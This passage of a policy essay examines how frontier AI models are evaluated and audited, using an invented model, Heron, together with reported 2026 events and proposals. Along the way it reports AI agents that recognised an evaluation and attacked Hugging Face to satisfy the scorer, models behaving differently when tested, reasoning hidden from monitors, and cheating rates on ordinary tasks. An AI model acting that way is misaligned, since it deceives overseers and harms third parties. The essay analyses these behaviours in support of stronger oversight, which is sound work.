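Suppose Heron recognises 80 percent of its test requests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 60 of the 300 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves with real users, so the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. If Heron recognises every test, the trials give no bound. Testers can't easily make this correction, because they don't know how many tests a model has recognised or whether recognising them changed its behaviour.

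A model that knows it is being tested may also behave worse. OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation, and trying to satisfy the scorer led them to attack Hugging Face. A tester who finds that a model knew it was being tested therefore can't assume that the model is more dangerous than it looked.

Developers can look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this may get harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects evaluation awareness to increase while the main methods of checking models' alignment degrade further (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

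### Safety cases

A safety case combines several imperfect pieces of evidence. The developer states a claim, sets out an argument for it, gives evidence for each step and lists the doubts that remain. For Heron, the claim might be that selling access through the company's website will not give novices substantial help in growing known viruses.

Because the version without safeguards did better than virologists, the argument rests on Heron's protections.

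| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block nearly all dangerous requests | They blocked all 3,000 in a test | A new jailbreak might work almost every time |
| Staff would ban anyone who got past the filters before Heron had helped much | Staff caught 19 of 20 testers who posed as attackers | An attacker could spread questions across many accounts |
| Customers get the version that the testers examined, with the filters on | The company checks its software records every day | An update could change how Heron behaves |
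| Outsiders can't steal the weights and run Heron without filters | A security firm tried and failed | The firm may have missed a flaw |

Multiplying the failure rates of two protections is valid only if they fail independently. The 3,000 clean trials put the filters' failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, and staff missed 1 attacker in 20. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is below about 1 in 20,000. But a disguise that fools the filters may also fool the staff, and if it always does, the staff check adds no protection.

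A safety case makes this kind of mistake easier to find because critics can go through the table and ask whether anyone tested the filters and the staff against the same disguise. They would have little to argue with if they saw only "300 tests, no failures".

The usual objection to a safety case is that it can persuade people without being sound. The developer, which wants to release the model, chooses the claim, selects the evidence and writes the argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treat a promise to write a viable safety case as easier to game than a limit based on a concrete measurement (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

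The July incident suggests they are right to worry. Someone writing a safety case for running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards could have argued that OpenAI had validated the sandbox, that the agents had no internet access and that they couldn't communicate with one another. Each claim would have sounded reasonable, but the conclusion that the run was safe would have been wrong.

But what OpenAI's staff saw in late May contradicted two of those three steps. If the safety case had listed the observations that would refute each step and said who had to be told about them, the company might have stopped the evaluations in time. A safety case is much more useful if the developer keeps trying to refute it after the tests begin, and if someone who doesn't benefit from the release can try too.

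### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI proposed using a single number to help decide when developers must show stronger safeguards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If that probability is always one tenth, the perplexity is 10.

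If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, its log-perplexity is −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and its perplexity is e raised to that power. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss, because developers measure it after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. OpenAI measured it on computer code that it had kept out of the training data (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

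Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of roughly 2 if he is using natural logarithms. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

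Perplexity avoids some of the problems with ordinary tests. The model doesn't have to carry out a task, so it can't refuse, and testers don't have to find the best way to prompt it. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computing operations misses. California's SB 53 uses such a count in its definition of a frontier model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), so the definition may not cover them.

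Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

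| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own graph has the same weakness over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

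Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. Companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation, according to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to increase a model's capabilities.

Even honest companies would report perplexities that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring perplexity per character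 would fix this particular problem.

Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, so Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to examine the training methods and data. They also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and the industry could improve the rules over time.

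Kaplan and Pachocki partly agree. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and leaves out advances made after pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures. According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have outside auditors inside the companies verify the results.

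Kaplan's strongest point is that a model can have a high loss and still be very capable. This is a good reason not to let a company skip safety work because its model's loss is above some limit. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a low loss, which indicates that a model is likely to be powerful. Perplexity could therefore be one of several triggers, any of which would require a developer to produce more evidence. Kaplan's measures would catch models like o3 that perplexity misses, but they are again vulnerable to weak elicitation and evaluation awareness, since a model that can evade monitoring might not show that ability in a test.

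## Who checks what developers report?

Non-profit evaluators, specialist companies and government institutes check some of what frontier developers report. The developer usually decides what they can see and can often review their findings before publication. No outsider appears to have audited a whole frontier company deeply enough to catch deliberate deception.

### What different checkers can see

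| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Time allowed | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through the public interface | METR's tests of DeepSeek's models | Usually the evaluator | No fixed limit | The evaluator |
| Tests with privileged access before release | Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Sometimes the developer | Usually a few weeks | The evaluator, often after the developer's review |
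| Review of a developer's risk report | METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | METR takes no fee | Typically weeks to a few months | The reviewer, though the developer may withhold parts of its own report |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Four organisations at OpenAI | OpenAI covers computing costs; at least one evaluator takes no fee | Six weeks to four months in two of the pilots | The evaluator, within limits that OpenAI sets |
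| Full audit of a company's practices | None yet | Normally the audited company | Months or years | The auditor, with a shortened public version |

Anyone with an account can test Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, through its public interface, and the developer has no say over the results. But testers can use Heron only with its filters on, so refusals may hide what it can do.

Testers with privileged access may be able to switch off a model's filters or use a version that doesn't refuse. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what companies allowed outside testers to do. Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, including METR, the British and American government institutes, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. None had continuous access for more than three weeks. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release, and OpenAI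 had the final say over which excerpts went into its system card.

Google DeepMind paid its testers and gave at least one of them more than three weeks, but it didn't name them. Its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The Chinese developer Z.ai offered unusually generous terms, letting evaluators publish without its approval once a model was out, but it later got an F for risk assessment in the institute's index. The institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

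### METR's reviews and exercises

METR has worked under several of these arrangements. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The three without company involvement cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR accepts no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

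When METR reviews a risk report, it examines the company's argument as well as its test results. For the February 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR unpublished passages and answered its questions, so METR could judge whether the omissions weakened the argument. But a reviewer who relies on a company's written answers can't easily tell whether they are complete. If Heron's developer forgot to mention a research model or hid it, the answers might still be consistent.

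METR also carried out two risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. In May it published a *Frontier Risk Report*, and in November it published an assessment of AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's research. The November report raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

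METR now proposes to work with developers on three questions:

- what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems;
- whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

A tester with only public access could answer none of these questions. Suppose Heron's developer trains it to stop writing down suspicious reasoning. Heron would look better in outside tests whether the training had removed the bad behaviour or only hidden it. An evaluator would need the training records, and probably earlier versions of the model, to have much chance of telling which had happened.

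### Evaluators inside the company

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

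Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can read models' unedited reasoning, safety case documents and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

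Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the July attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public.

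Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a longer pilot. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, across training, evaluation and internal use. However, NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

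OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. A company has good reasons to protect trade secrets and private conversations, but Von Arx's objection is strong. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in May that colleagues handling a related problem in July failed to understand. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have connected the two, but one who had to request each interview would first have needed to know whom to ask.

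Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is also far more than a six-week pilot can provide.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independent assessment" can mean a three-week test or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish assessments by how confident an auditor can be. The costs are their rough estimates.

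| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit could catch | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, training logs, computing records and safety decisions; staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
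| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; relevant staff and internal communications | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, computer chips and sites, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

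Suppose Heron's developer secretly trains a second, more dangerous model. An AAL-1 auditor examines the models the company provides, so it would probably never learn of this one. An AAL-2 auditor might find a clue in an interview or a sample of computing records, but would have to assume the sample was representative. An AAL-3 auditor would account for all the company's computing power, so a large training run would be hard to hide unless the company had falsified the records. AAL-4 allows for falsified records, so the auditor would also inspect the hardware.

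A narrow audit can give a misleading result even when the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess a product correctly and still misjudge the company that makes it. An audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have correctly found its safeguards sound but missed the research model that attacked Hugging Face a month later.

They consider METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. OpenAI's embedded pilots have some features of AAL-2, such as access to safety case documents and many internal transcripts, but each pilot covers a narrow subject. No company appears to have completed an AAL-2 audit.

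Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a developer with Heron's $2 billion in annual revenue, several million dollars a year would be a small expense. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend partly on technology that isn't ready, such as reliable ways to prove how a company used its chips. Both also require more openness than any developer has offered. Several of the proposal's authors have an interest in auditing because they work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but the limits it sets out for each level would apply whoever did the audits.

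### How independent are the checkers?

An auditor that depends on a company for money may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other industries, a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. An auditor that charged every frontier developer the same would need more than ten clients to stay below 10 percent, and the *AI Safety Index* covers only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. A levy on all developers, with a public body distributing the money, would be one way to do this.

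Refusing fees only partly removes an evaluator's dependence on developers. METR uses free model access from developers for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it could lose something of value if its relationship with a developer ended.

Companies can also choose who checks them. It is reasonable for OpenAI to vet people who will see its secrets, but a company that chooses its own evaluator could pick the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder to buy a shallow audit. A company could still choose the auditor known to be the most lenient, so it would be better for a regulator to assign one.

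The hope of being invited back may influence even an unpaid evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while negotiating access for the second. Longer contracts would reduce this pressure, and a legal right of access would reduce it further.

Non-disclosure terms can leave readers unaware of what an evaluator couldn't see or say. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it should have a deadline. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that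 affected its own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

Few experts are available, and many have worked for developers or hold shares in them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

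One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about current employment. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. The disclosure doesn't show that the talks changed the assessment, but readers shouldn't have to depend on evaluators to volunteer such facts.

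AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman cites a stricter rule for American heart-disease guidelines, under which experts with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

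A similar compromise could work for AI. Banning everyone with industry ties might leave too few qualified auditors, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties. They also recommend public registers of financial interests and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and waiting periods, but rules written by the audited company can't replace rules from an outside body.

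AI auditors have no established accreditation system, so a company can call almost any outside review an audit. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. This body could inspect audits and remove an auditor's accreditation. A new AI auditor currently has little to lose except its reputation, and outsiders can rarely see enough of its work to judge its quality.

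### Comparing companies without their permission

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test its public products. Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security services, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models, and the company says it publishes every result.

One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Two older or smaller models cheated much more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A buyer couldn't make this comparison from system cards if each developer used its own test.

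Attempts to get help with biological weapons got past Astra's safeguards 2.9 percent of the time and Neon's 6.2 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 tries on Astra or 11 on Neon. In practice, a company might ban the attacker first, or one successful trick might work every time.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes them hard for outsiders to judge. Gray Swan also has conflicts of interest. It sells protection, so it benefits when customers worry about weak safeguards, and it may not want to embarrass a large client. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI used Gray Swan's testing platform for GPT-5. OpenAI's models now lead the cheating table. That isn't evidence of favouritism, but readers should know about the connection.

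Other evaluators can help by measuring the same behaviour independently. UK AISI has used an automated monitor to look for models that break the rules of their tests or go beyond the permitted scope. AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. If evaluators with different methods and funding rank the same models similarly, a conflict of interest at one of them matters much less.

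## What should be published, and what should only regulators see?

Developers can publish most of what outsiders need to judge a safety test without helping anyone cause harm. The main exceptions are test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and answers that someone could follow as instructions. Vetted reviewers or governments can examine these privately. Current rules divide the evidence differently. California lets developers publish summaries with very little evidence, the EU's regulator receives much more than the public does, and the US government hasn't even published the procedure for its own reviews.

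### What publication adds

A regulator with a complete report on Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, may still need help from the public. Regulators employ few virologists, and outside experts sometimes notice what officials and developers miss. For example, when OpenAI's virology scores did not show o3's lead over o1, the test's designers could explain the reason because OpenAI had published the format of its questions.

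Publication also lets a hospital compare Heron with a rival, which it can't do if only a regulator has both reports. McCaslin and colleagues note that published evaluations can give society time to put protections in place before a dangerous ability arrives. If Heron's developer published a warning that it expected its next model to design DNA that gets past screening, companies that make DNA to order could start improving their checks.

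Private disclosure also leaves nobody to check the regulator. Suppose the EU's AI Office read that Heron was one point below a risk tier, and the office took no action. Its inaction could be a sensible decision or an oversight, but the public wouldn't know that the office had a decision to make.

### Reasons to withhold details

A careless report could teach an attacker a step in growing a virus, or draw attention to a method that few people had considered. Publishing test questions can also ruin them, because developers may train later models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. If Heron's developer published all 200 of its virology questions, a high score for the next model might show only that it had memorised the answers.

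Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold material from the public. A company may have spent months learning how to get the best performance from its models, and competitors would like to know how. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a deleted paragraph contained a valuable technique or an embarrassing result.

GovAI discusses a limit that would help with this problem in outside assessments. It resembles a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or third-party confidential information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. GovAI also describes a weaker arrangement, in which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that someone had examined Heron in October and that the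 results were never published. They might become suspicious, but they wouldn't know what was wrong.

### Sorting the details of one biological evaluation

Heron outscored virologists on its virology test. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives some guidance on which details Heron's developer could hold back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives more in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which divides information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted experts, and private. The table applies both sets of guidance to Heron.

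| Detail | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, refusals, the virologists' average and the test's limitations | Everyone | They show how capable Heron is without teaching any virology |
| One sample question, with the virus and key steps blanked out | Everyone | It shows how hard the test is |
| Hours spent getting Heron's best performance, and the kinds of tools it had | Everyone | They show whether the testers made a serious effort |
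| The other 199 questions and the answer key | Vetted reviewers | Reviewers can look for errors without spoiling the test |
| Exact prompts, and the topics on which Heron did best | Vetted reviewers | They could direct an attacker to Heron's most useful answers |
| The full misuse scenario, including the virus and the hardest steps | Vetted reviewers, or only government if the possible harm is extreme | It could serve as a plan |
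| A jailbreak that still defeats Heron's filters | The developer, whoever found it, and government | Anyone who read it could use it |
| Training data that made Heron better at virology | The developer and, where necessary, government | It could help someone build a similar model |

A sample question can be informative even with parts of it removed. In STREAM's example, the tester blanks out the pathogen, the trait under study and about 600 words of laboratory procedure. Readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed protocol, and they can learn from a note that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test.

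STREAM asks for an independent body, such as a government institute, to vouch for hidden details. That body might confirm that Heron's other 199 questions are about as hard as the sample. Reviewers will sometimes need other private information to vouch for such details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a system prompt can show whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because its instructions forbade an answer.

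Some of the information listed in the table won't stay secret forever. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer could share a jailbreak more widely once it has fixed the weakness it exploits, or after a set period such as 12 months.

STREAM and the forum disagree about how much developers should publish about elicitation. STREAM asks them to publish their methods in detail, including example prompts if possible. The forum would publish only general principles or the amount of effort and share the rest with trusted experts, though it acknowledges that many experts want full publication. A reasonable compromise for Heron is to publish the amount of effort and show reviewers the prompts, provided the reviewers say publicly whether the testers did a good job.

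The forum's advice on alarming results is harder to accept. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But if the model has crossed a capability threshold, the forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Heron's developer could use this advice to hide that its model outperforms virologists, just when buyers and the public have most reason to know. Attackers would learn from the published comparison that Heron is worth trying to jailbreak, but not how to do it. Anthropic already publishes this kind of comparison for Mythos 5.1.

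### What California and the EU let companies withhold

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to the text in AGORA, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. If Heron's developer cut a passage about weak filters from its safety framework, readers would at least know that something was missing and the reason the company gave.

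This is a good rule, but companies can often avoid it. SB 53 requires only a summary of the risk assessment for a new model. Heron's developer could write that it had tested for biological risk and found the risk acceptable, without mentioning the score or the virologists. Because this wouldn't count as a redaction, the developer wouldn't have to justify it. When a company does redact something, the law doesn't require it to send the state an unredacted copy.

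The EU's regulator gets much more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires companies that sign to give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security laws. EU law protects the confidentiality of what they submit. Because of the exception, the AI Office could miss important evidence about American models. For example, if the US government classified its own test results on Heron, the developer might have to leave them out.

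The public version is a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published, and the measure on publication doesn't require it to mark or explain what it removed. It has to publish the summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

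A better rule would give the regulator the full report, as in the EU, and require the developer to mark and justify each deletion in the public version, as in California. An official could then compare the two versions and challenge any deletion that protected only the company's reputation. To close the gap in SB 53, the rule would also have to list facts that the public version must include, such as the score and the expert baseline.

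Under the EU Code, the public can also learn about a model from independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies' disclosure rules must normally let evaluators who test in good faith publish within 30 business days, although a serious risk can justify a longer delay. An evaluator could therefore report a problem with Heron that the developer had left out of its summary.

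### The unpublished American framework

The US government classifies the benchmarks it uses to decide which models are "covered" by its voluntary reviews. This secrecy is easy to defend because the tests measure hacking ability and could reveal weaknesses that officials know about. Secrecy about the framework for the reviews is harder to defend, because an attacker would gain very little from learning how long a review can last or how a company can dispute a decision.

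In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed it for selected companies, but most smaller and open-source developers were left out. A start-up might have to guess whether its next model needed a review, while its largest competitors could plan for one. The public also doesn't know which companies take part. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) did not name them when he discussed the programme in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

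A lawsuit has revealed little more about the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

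Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to notice an error. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models against the standard. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

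This would give classified tests something like the vetted reviewers in Heron's table. But the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to criticise it. The government should publish the framework whether or not it adopts Liu's proposal.

### Does liability make companies less candid?

Companies have some reason to fear that honest reports will be used against them, because non-profit groups suing five AI developers in California are already using those developers' own warnings about AI in this way.

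Companies in other industries have hidden safety evidence, but these cases don't show that liability is the main cause. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Both companies had reason to protect their sales as well as to avoid lawsuits, so weaker liability might not have made them more honest. Liability can also force disclosure, as it did when lawsuits against American tobacco companies made millions of internal documents public.

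Aviation gives more support to the claim. US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA, because pilots who expected punishment might keep quiet. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that promptly report near misses, while leaving them liable for harm. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have reported sooner the times when, according to California's complaint, it lost control of agents during testing.

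Legislators have already tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Companies that sign the EU Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that wording probably wouldn't stop an American court from considering the facts in a report.

Vague or reassuring statements carry legal risks too. In its case against OpenAI, California challenges the company's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. A developer worried about a similar case should make its claims more accurate, even if that makes them less comforting.

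Liability probably makes companies' voluntary statements more guarded, but there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is. It has less effect on facts that companies must disclose, because a lawyer can remove a candid opinion from Heron's report but not an expert comparison that the law requires.

### Do reporting duties burden small companies?

A report costs roughly the same to write whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so small companies pay more in proportion to their revenue. This happened in the United States after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed new checks on public companies' financial controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from an outside audit of those controls.

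An outside audit of an AI developer could have the same effect. Even the most limited type that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 6 to 12 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million a year, but at most 0.03 percent for Heron's developer.

SB 53 largely avoids this problem. It requires no audit, and its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations have a few lighter duties, which cost very little compared with the run itself.

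The complaint is stronger in the EU, where the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and no minimum revenue applies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and want the European Commission to update it. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways, and may exempt them from some reporting.

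Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A start-up with almost no sales could build a model as good at virology as Heron. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

For such a start-up, writing up the results would cost much less than running the test, especially if the company has to recruit virologists for comparison. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little work for a company that already tests rigorously, and they found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of its criteria. The start-up could avoid some of the expense of testing by using a public benchmark whose designers had already tested experts.

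## Do companies and governments act on evaluation findings?

AI companies sometimes delay, restrict or abandon a model after a bad test result, but the clearest recent cases followed the company's own tests. There is much less public evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings, and governments have almost never issued a binding order in response to one.

### How often companies document a response

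The main evidence on outside evaluators' findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published through Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then looked for public signs that anyone had acted on them.

| What the study counted | Number |
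|---|---|
| Reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without an adequate public response from the company | 154 |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 |
| Adverse findings that led to binding government action | 1 |

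A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible safety hazard of a kind described in developers' own safety frameworks. The last condition makes the findings harder for developers to dismiss, because they wrote the frameworks.

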